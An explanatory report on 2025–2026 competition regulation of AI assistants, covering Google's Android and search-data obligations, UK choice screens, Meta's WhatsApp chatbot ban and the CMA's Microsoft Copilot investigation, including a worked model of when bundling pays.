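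Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the certification process gives Google too much control over its competitors. Google approves the outside certifiers, can suspend an assistant that it believes is causing serious harm, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some criteria are also vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. The five features include the ones rivals most need to compete with Gemini, so slow or biased certification could preserve much of Google's advantage. The Commission requires a decision on each application within four weeks, but a deadline does little to prevent unjustified refusals. An appeals body that Google did not appoint would have protected rivals better.

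The privacy risk in search data comes mostly from combining searches. Someone's searches for their street, doctor and employer may each reveal little but together identify them. Google must therefore remove account names, IP addresses and exact times so that recipients cannot readily link one person's queries. It must also delete unusually long queries and those containing rare terms, such as full names or account numbers. According to PPC Land, a word counts as rare if fewer than 50 users have searched for it.

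Finally, under a technique called k-anonymity, each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language in the data. If a group would be too small, Google must broaden the location or leave out queries. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000 people. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before receiving it and at least once a year afterwards.

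These protections make the data less useful because the filter removes many unusual queries, which are the ones a small search engine can learn the most from. Unusual combinations of common words can still get through, so the dataset should be much better than Google's first offer. The Commission accepts that some risk of identification remains but considers it insignificant, and it can revise the measures if independent testing shows otherwise.

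The Commission's deadlines for the two decisions are as follows:

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | Send the Commission an application form for search data and publish a webpage for applicants |
| September 2026 | Provide template licences and sample data, and submit cost estimates |
| November 2026 | Finish the anonymised dataset |
| January 2027 | Finalise the price and start sharing data |
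| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the Android features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants respond to their own wake words on one phone, in Android 19 |

### Choice screens in the UK

The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025. It noted that more than 90% of UK searches took place on Google. The designation covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that under review.

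In January 2026 the CMA proposed four conduct requirements. In June it imposed three of them, which cover fair ranking, data portability and publishers' control over the use of their content in AI features. The fourth would make Google show people a choice screen of search services. On 23 September the CMA (2026) published a new version of this requirement that lets AI assistants appear on the screen if they meet technical, security and other criteria. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reported that the CMA cited people's growing use of assistants for search and Google's own changes to its search service.

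People would see the choice screen when they set up a new Android phone or first opened Chrome, and could not skip it. They could try a rival for at least a week before committing, and would get a reminder once a year. According to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), the screen would have 12 places. If more than 12 providers qualified, the five most popular would get places and the other seven would be drawn at random from the rest. With 20 qualifying providers, each of the 15 less popular ones would have a 7 in 15 chance of a place.

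The small search engine DuckDuckGo objects to the popularity measure, which would initially be downloads from Google's app store. People download AI apps for many purposes besides search, so these apps could take the guaranteed places from search engines. DuckDuckGo says its selection rate in France tripled after it reached the top five. OpenAI supports including assistants but objects to Google deciding which potential competitors qualify.

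Google argues that AI assistants fall outside the search activity covered by its designation, and that including them could push smaller search engines off the screen and reduce visits to publishers' websites. In February it had warned the CMA that the original proposals would cause "decision fatigue", and it offered a central setting for changing the default search service instead. The argument about scope is weaker than it looks, because the designation determines which of Google's activities the CMA can regulate and need not limit which rivals can benefit. But the CMA would be treating ChatGPT as a search service while leaving Gemini outside the designation, and that distinction will be harder to defend as the products become more alike.

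On 5 November the CMA was still considering responses on the Google search user choice rule (Wraight, 2026). It expects to decide by the end of the year.

### The US search ruling

American restrictions on how Google distributes Gemini came from an antitrust case about search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. His remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 also covered AI, because Google could have used similar contracts to promote Gemini. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can still pay for placement, but Mehta later limited default contracts to one year.

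Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He gave competition from AI as one reason for restraint, because he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

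KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that Google would probably remain the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers unless regulators restricted its payments for that position. It also pointed to Apple's agreement to use Gemini for AI features on iPhones as a sign that Google's default deals were spreading to assistants. Supplying the model behind Apple's features is different from making the Gemini app the default, but the agreement does give Google a large new customer in Apple, the maker of Android's main rival. Turkey's competition authority has also been investigating Google in 2026.

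### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Meta began adding its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. That October it changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar companies whose main product was an AI chatbot. The ban took effect in January 2026 for companies already on WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

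Italy's competition authority acted first, opening an investigation in July 2025 into whether Meta had abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, a possible case of tying. It added the new terms to the case in November, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy during the investigation.

The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called this "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The temporary antitrust order was the first of its kind since 2019 (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*). It lasts until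 the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it does not comply.

Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that, in the full decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban.

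Meta's complaint about price has some merit. The search-data decision lets Google recover its costs, while Meta must provide free messages to companies that could afford to pay. But the order restores the terms that applied before the ban, which makes sense for a temporary measure. A fee high enough to keep rivals out would also have made Meta's offer of access worthless.

### Do defaults win users?

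ChatGPT still appears to lead Gemini despite Google's control of Android. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants UK regulators to treat ChatGPT as a Google Search alternative*. In February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Monthly counts are normally higher than weekly ones because they include more occasional users, so the real gap is probably wider. Meta said in May 2025 that Meta AI had 1 billion monthly users across its apps.

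These figures weaken a simple version of the regulators' concern, since hundreds of millions of people chose an assistant that did not come with their phone. But Gemini was growing quickly, from a reported 400 million monthly users in May 2025, and Meta AI reached a billion people largely through apps they already used. Default placement seems to help an assistant reach a large audience, but it has not displaced ChatGPT.

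The totals can't show how much of the growth came from placement. Google also released better models and a popular image generator while Gemini was growing, and ChatGPT had the advantage of becoming famous first. A person who taps Meta AI once in WhatsApp may count the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day, and many people use several assistants. The companies publish worldwide figures, which can't show what happens on Android phones in Europe, or how many users ChatGPT would have had if it could already do everything Gemini does on those phones.

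DuckDuckGo's experience in France is closer to a test of placement, because the product was the same before and after it reached the top five. But the evidence comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, and growing popularity may have helped raise both its position and its selection rate. Researchers could learn more after August 2027 by comparing how much people use rival assistants on Android phones in the EU and in countries where Google keeps the old restrictions.

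## Copilot and Microsoft's business software, 2025 and 2026

Employers usually choose the software that people use at work, and most UK businesses rely on Microsoft's. Copilot is built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, which gives it an advantage in offices much like Gemini's on Android phones. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Designation would allow the CMA to write rules on how Microsoft bundles Copilot and how well rival assistants can work with Office. The case grew out of an earlier dispute about the price of running Microsoft software on other companies' clouds.

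### From cloud licensing to office software

A business that rents servers from Amazon or Google may still want to run Microsoft's server and database software on them, which requires a licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* explains that Microsoft's terms may make this software more expensive on a rival's cloud than on Azure. Suppose a licence costs £30 a month on Azure and £50 on Amazon's cloud. Amazon would have to charge £20 less than Microsoft for computing power to match its total price, even if Amazon's servers were just as good.

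In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a market investigation into cloud services and found that Microsoft's licensing was harming competition. It left any remedy to the new strategic market status regime. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that month that designation could take nine months or more and a remedy another nine, so the harm might continue until 2027 or beyond. The CMA's older powers allowed binding remedies within six months of the report. The forecast has held up, since the CMA has still not designated Microsoft.

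Microsoft rejects the finding. In its response to the new investigation, Microsoft (2026) said its licence fees were a very small fraction of what Amazon and Google earn from the cloud. It also pointed out that Google's cloud revenue had grown by 63% in a year and Amazon's by 28%, and that the CMA had stopped gathering information for the earlier inquiry in 2024. The growth figures show that Microsoft has not stopped its rivals from expanding, but they are weaker evidence about customers who depend on Microsoft's server software, because demand for AI drove much of the growth. For those customers, the extra licence fee matters as a share of their own bill rather than of Amazon's revenue.

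On 25 March 2026, the CMA's board decided to investigate only Microsoft's business software and to monitor changes that Amazon and Microsoft had announced to give cloud customers more choice (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). The CMA said in the same document that its chair, Doug Gurr, formerly of Amazon, had recused himself from the decision. By October, the CMA had concluded that further action could still improve choice in the cloud (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

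### What the designation would cover

The investigation opened on 14 May 2026 and covers five activities. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) gives the following figures for organisations in the UK, mostly for the 2025 financial year:

| Activity | Main Microsoft products | Scale in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint | 20–30 million users |
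| PC operating system | Windows 11 | 15–25 million users of bundles that include it |
| Server operating system | Windows Server | 30–40% of operating system use on Azure (2024) |
| Database software | SQL Server | $0.5–1 billion in revenue from bundles that include it |
| Security software | Entra ID, Active Directory, Intune, Defender | 20–30 million users; $1–1.5 billion in revenue |

From the start, the CMA's case covered the Copilot features in the Office apps and the assistant in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The CMA said it would investigate how far the case should also cover Microsoft's other AI products.

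The CMA suggested treating all five activities as one "business software ecosystem", because organisations combine them to build a working environment. Microsoft argues that they are distinct products with different customers and competitors. Its argument is reasonable for servers. Microsoft says Linux runs more than two-thirds of customers' computing on Azure, which is consistent with the CMA's figure for Windows Server. Windows Server alone would be a weaker candidate for designation than Office, but grouping lets the CMA assess the two together.

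### Is Microsoft's position entrenched?

Microsoft's large user numbers show that its software is important, but they don't show that customers are unable to leave. The CMA must look at least five years ahead and decide whether any market power is likely to last. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that in October the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when they switch. These barriers include Microsoft's commercial practices and the way its products work better with each other, which encourage customers who have one product to take another.

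An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) gave the CMA more detail on these barriers. It cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office, has 77% of the market for online office software for businesses. It also said that 98% of English councils use Microsoft products and that public-sector contracts typically run for at least three years. Staff have trained on the software, and a presentation that a consultant makes in another program may display differently when a client opens it. The provider competes with Copilot, so it has an interest in the outcome, but most of these barriers are familiar to people who have worked in an office.

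Microsoft replies that customers already mix products. It names Google Workspace as a strong rival to its suite, and Slack and Zoom as successful specialists. It also cites a report by Okta that 48% of Okta's customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But Okta sells software for signing in to workplace services, which is most useful to companies with many suppliers, so its customers probably mix products more than most companies do.

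*Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), by the US technology think tank ITIF, points out that the EU has designated Windows under the Digital Markets Act but not Microsoft's office software or AI. That doesn't help Microsoft much, because the Act applies only to listed types of service, and office suites are not listed.

### The dispute over Copilot

Microsoft offers businesses two main versions of Copilot. Copilot Chat answers questions using the web and comes at no extra charge with most business subscriptions. The paid version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can also use a person's emails, meetings and files.

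This access matters a great deal for office work. To prepare someone for a client meeting, an assistant needs to find the latest emails, the draft contract and whatever a colleague promised on a Teams call. Microsoft gathers this information for Copilot through a system called Work IQ. According to the anonymous provider, a customer who wants a rival's assistant to use Work IQ must also buy a Copilot licence. Rivals can get some of this information by other routes, but the provider says these give poorer access to Teams meetings, protected files and documents the user has open.

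The provider also complains that Copilot gets the best positions inside Office and Teams, and that the free version makes Copilot the default before customers have compared it with alternatives. It raises a further concern about data from GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained AI models on data from people on its free and individual Copilot plans unless they opt out. Competitors do not appear to get that data, so Microsoft could gain the kind of feedback loop that the CMA described in 2023.

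Microsoft says Copilot is an optional paid add-on that an employer's administrators control. That is accurate for the paid version but leaves out Copilot Chat. Microsoft also says customers can connect AI products from Google, Anthropic and others through the same technical interfaces it uses itself, and that it supports open standards for connecting AI agents to data. An interface can be open to rivals and still require their customers to pay for Copilot, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The CMA can test the rest of the dispute by giving Copilot and a rival the same task in the same user account and comparing what each can access.

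Security is Microsoft's best argument for keeping some control. In May 2026 Microsoft tested how Copilot and other AI tools handled files in SharePoint, its document storage service, and reported that some outside tools did not apply rules meant to prevent leaks of confidential information. Employers would have good reason to worry about this. But Microsoft ran the test itself, and the CMA would need to know whether the rivals had neglected these rules or could not get the technical access to apply them.

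The provider wants Microsoft to build Copilot using only the interfaces it makes public. Any fault in an interface would then affect Copilot too, so Microsoft would have a commercial reason to fix it. This rule would be easier to enforce than a general duty of equal treatment, though it could delay new features while Microsoft made each interface safe for outsiders. The provider also asks for bans on making Copilot the default and on bundling it with Office. It opposes voluntary commitments, citing the European Commission's €561 million fine against Microsoft in 2013 for failing to show Windows users the choice of browsers it had promised.

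### The October proposal and the responses

The CMA published a roadmap of possible measures with its proposed decision. The roadmap covers cloud licensing, interoperability, AI features in office software, communication apps and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA plans to examine how Microsoft bundles its products and wants to make it easier for other developers to connect their products to Microsoft's. Before acting on AI, it intends to investigate further whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether rivals can compete with Copilot on equal terms, so it has not yet reached a view on whether Microsoft is foreclosing rival assistants.

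Most respondents to the CMA want it to go ahead. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour after the first consultation in June. Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, office software and AI, backed the October proposal. So did the Open Cloud Coalition, which cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's cloud licensing costs the UK public sector about £60 million a year. The estimate does not cover Copilot.

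Customers' views would be more useful than competitors'. A parish council was among the customers who responded in June, and the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) describes interviews that the CMA commissioned with Microsoft's UK customers about how they buy software and whether they could switch. Microsoft told the CMA in the autumn that customers choose its products for their value, that the proposed scope was too broad, and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, and any rules would come later.

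The CMA has opened a separate consumer protection case about Microsoft's Personal and Family subscriptions. It is looking at whether Microsoft gave customers clear information about their options when it added Copilot and changed the plans (CMA, *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*). The case is not about foreclosure, and the CMA has made no finding.

### Why bundling may not pay

Microsoft might not gain anything by shutting out better assistants. In a hypothetical example, every customer values an office suite at £20 a month, and the suite costs its maker nothing to supply. An assistant costs £4 a month to run and is useful only with the suite. The suite maker's own assistant is worth £8 a month to each customer. Several rivals offer one worth £10, and competition keeps its price at the £4 running cost.

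If the maker sells the suite alone, a customer can buy a rival's assistant worth £10 for £4 and gain £6. That gain raises what the customer will pay for the suite to £26. If the maker instead sells the suite only as a bundle with its own assistant, it can charge £28, but running the assistant costs £4, which leaves a profit of £24. The rivals sell nothing, because a customer who already has an assistant worth £8 will not pay £4 for one that is only £2 better. But the maker earns £2 less than it would by selling the suite alone.

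According to the classic Chicago School argument, tying does not pay. A firm that controls the main product can profit from a rival's better add-on by charging more for the main product, so it should welcome the rival.

### When bundling protects the suite

The economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman replied in 2002, in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries*. They showed that tying can be profitable if a rival that sells the add-on might later replace the main product. Early sales of the add-on may give the rival the money and customers it needs to replace it.

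Suppose the example runs for two periods, and a pound in the second is worth as much as a pound in the first. If the maker bundles from the start, the rivals leave and it earns £24 twice, or £48. If it sells the suite separately, it earns £26 in the first period. The rivals survive, and there is a chance *p* that they wipe out the suite's profit in the second. The maker can then expect:

£26 + £26 × (1 − *p*) = £52 − £26*p*

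Bundling earns £48 and selling separately earns £52 − £26*p*, so bundling is more profitable when *p* is above 2/13, or about 15%. At a 10% chance, selling separately earns £49.40 and is still the better choice. At 30% it earns only £44.20, so the maker would rather bundle an inferior assistant to protect the suite.

Customers are no worse off in the first period, because the maker charges them as much as the software is worth to them either way. They lose later if competition would have given them a better suite or a lower price.

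### Does the argument fit AI agents?

In the example, rivals cannot survive without selling to the suite's customers. This assumption is doubtful for the largest AI companies, because ChatGPT and Claude are useful without Office and their developers earn money from consumers and programmers. If rivals that the maker has shut out still have a 20% chance of replacing the suite, bundling earns only £43.20 on average and pays only if *p* is above about 34%. The assumption is more realistic for small companies that make assistants only for office work.

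It also assumes that an assistant could replace the suite. This was hard to imagine when assistants only drafted emails, but an agent that can write a report, build a financial model and send the results to a colleague may give people less reason to open Word or Excel. Companies would still need to store files and control who can see them, and Microsoft sells services for both.

Each side's argument about this threat weakens its own case. Microsoft told the CMA that AI is lowering the barriers to building business software and that powerful assistants are inconsistent with entrenched market power. If so, *p* is high, and Microsoft has more reason to shut rivals out. The anonymous provider called it a "near certainty" that Microsoft would keep its position, which implies a low *p* and makes a defensive motive less plausible. The provider could answer that Microsoft's position is secure because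 Microsoft favours Copilot, but the CMA would need evidence of that.

The classic argument also rests on a weak assumption, that the maker can raise the price of the suite whenever a rival's assistant makes it more valuable. Three-year contracts may prevent this. If the suite's price stayed at £20, the maker would earn £20 by selling it separately and still earn £24 from the bundle. Bundling would then be more profitable immediately, even if nothing threatened the suite.

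A company can also get the same result without a formal bundle. If poor access to emails and meetings cut the value of the rivals' assistant from £10 to £7, customers would prefer the software maker's own assistant, which is worth £8 and costs the same to run. The dispute over Work IQ may therefore matter more than whether Copilot is optional.

Bundling can also be profitable for harmless reasons. If good engineering made the maker's integrated assistant worth £11, the bundle would earn £27 and customers would get the better product. The CMA therefore has to work out how much of Copilot's advantage comes from engineering and how much from access that Microsoft keeps for itself.

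The closest evidence comes from Microsoft Teams, which Microsoft had tied to its office suites. In a September 2025 decision, quoted by the anonymous provider, the European Commission wrote that the tie had helped Microsoft keep its position in its core office applications. The Commission called this a "defensive leveraging strategy" and noted that Microsoft itself had recognised that it "has been effective over time". This closely matches Carlton and Waldman's theory. But the Commission closed the case by accepting commitments from Microsoft, without formally finding an infringement. A meeting app is also a smaller threat to Office than a capable AI agent.

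### Copilot and its rivals at work

Microsoft has so far sold paid Copilot seats for only a small share of its customers' staff. In January 2026, more than two years after the product's launch, it told investors that it had 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats. That is about one for every 30 of the more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365 as a whole. OpenAI, which had no office suite through which to sell ChatGPT, had reported 7 million workplace seats in November 2025.

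These figures suggest that Microsoft cannot simply push its customers into buying Copilot. They are weaker evidence against foreclosure, because Microsoft still had about twice as many paid seats as OpenAI, and its total leaves out users of the free Copilot Chat. A company that decides the free version is good enough may never pay for a rival, and that lost sale would not appear in either firm's count.

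Microsoft prefers to cite the total audiences of ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini had passed 900 million monthly users by May 2026. These totals are good evidence that OpenAI and Google can survive without access to Office, but they combine personal and business use, so they don't measure how often UK employers choose a rival over Copilot.

Many companies may also pay for two assistants at first. In the Teams case, the Commission found that this did not protect competitors, because most customers gradually moved most of their work to one product, and Teams was already installed and seemed free. The same could happen with Copilot Chat, although people can notice differences in quality more easily between AI answers than between video calls. The CMA could check whether this is happening by comparing how much employees use each assistant over time at companies that pay for both.
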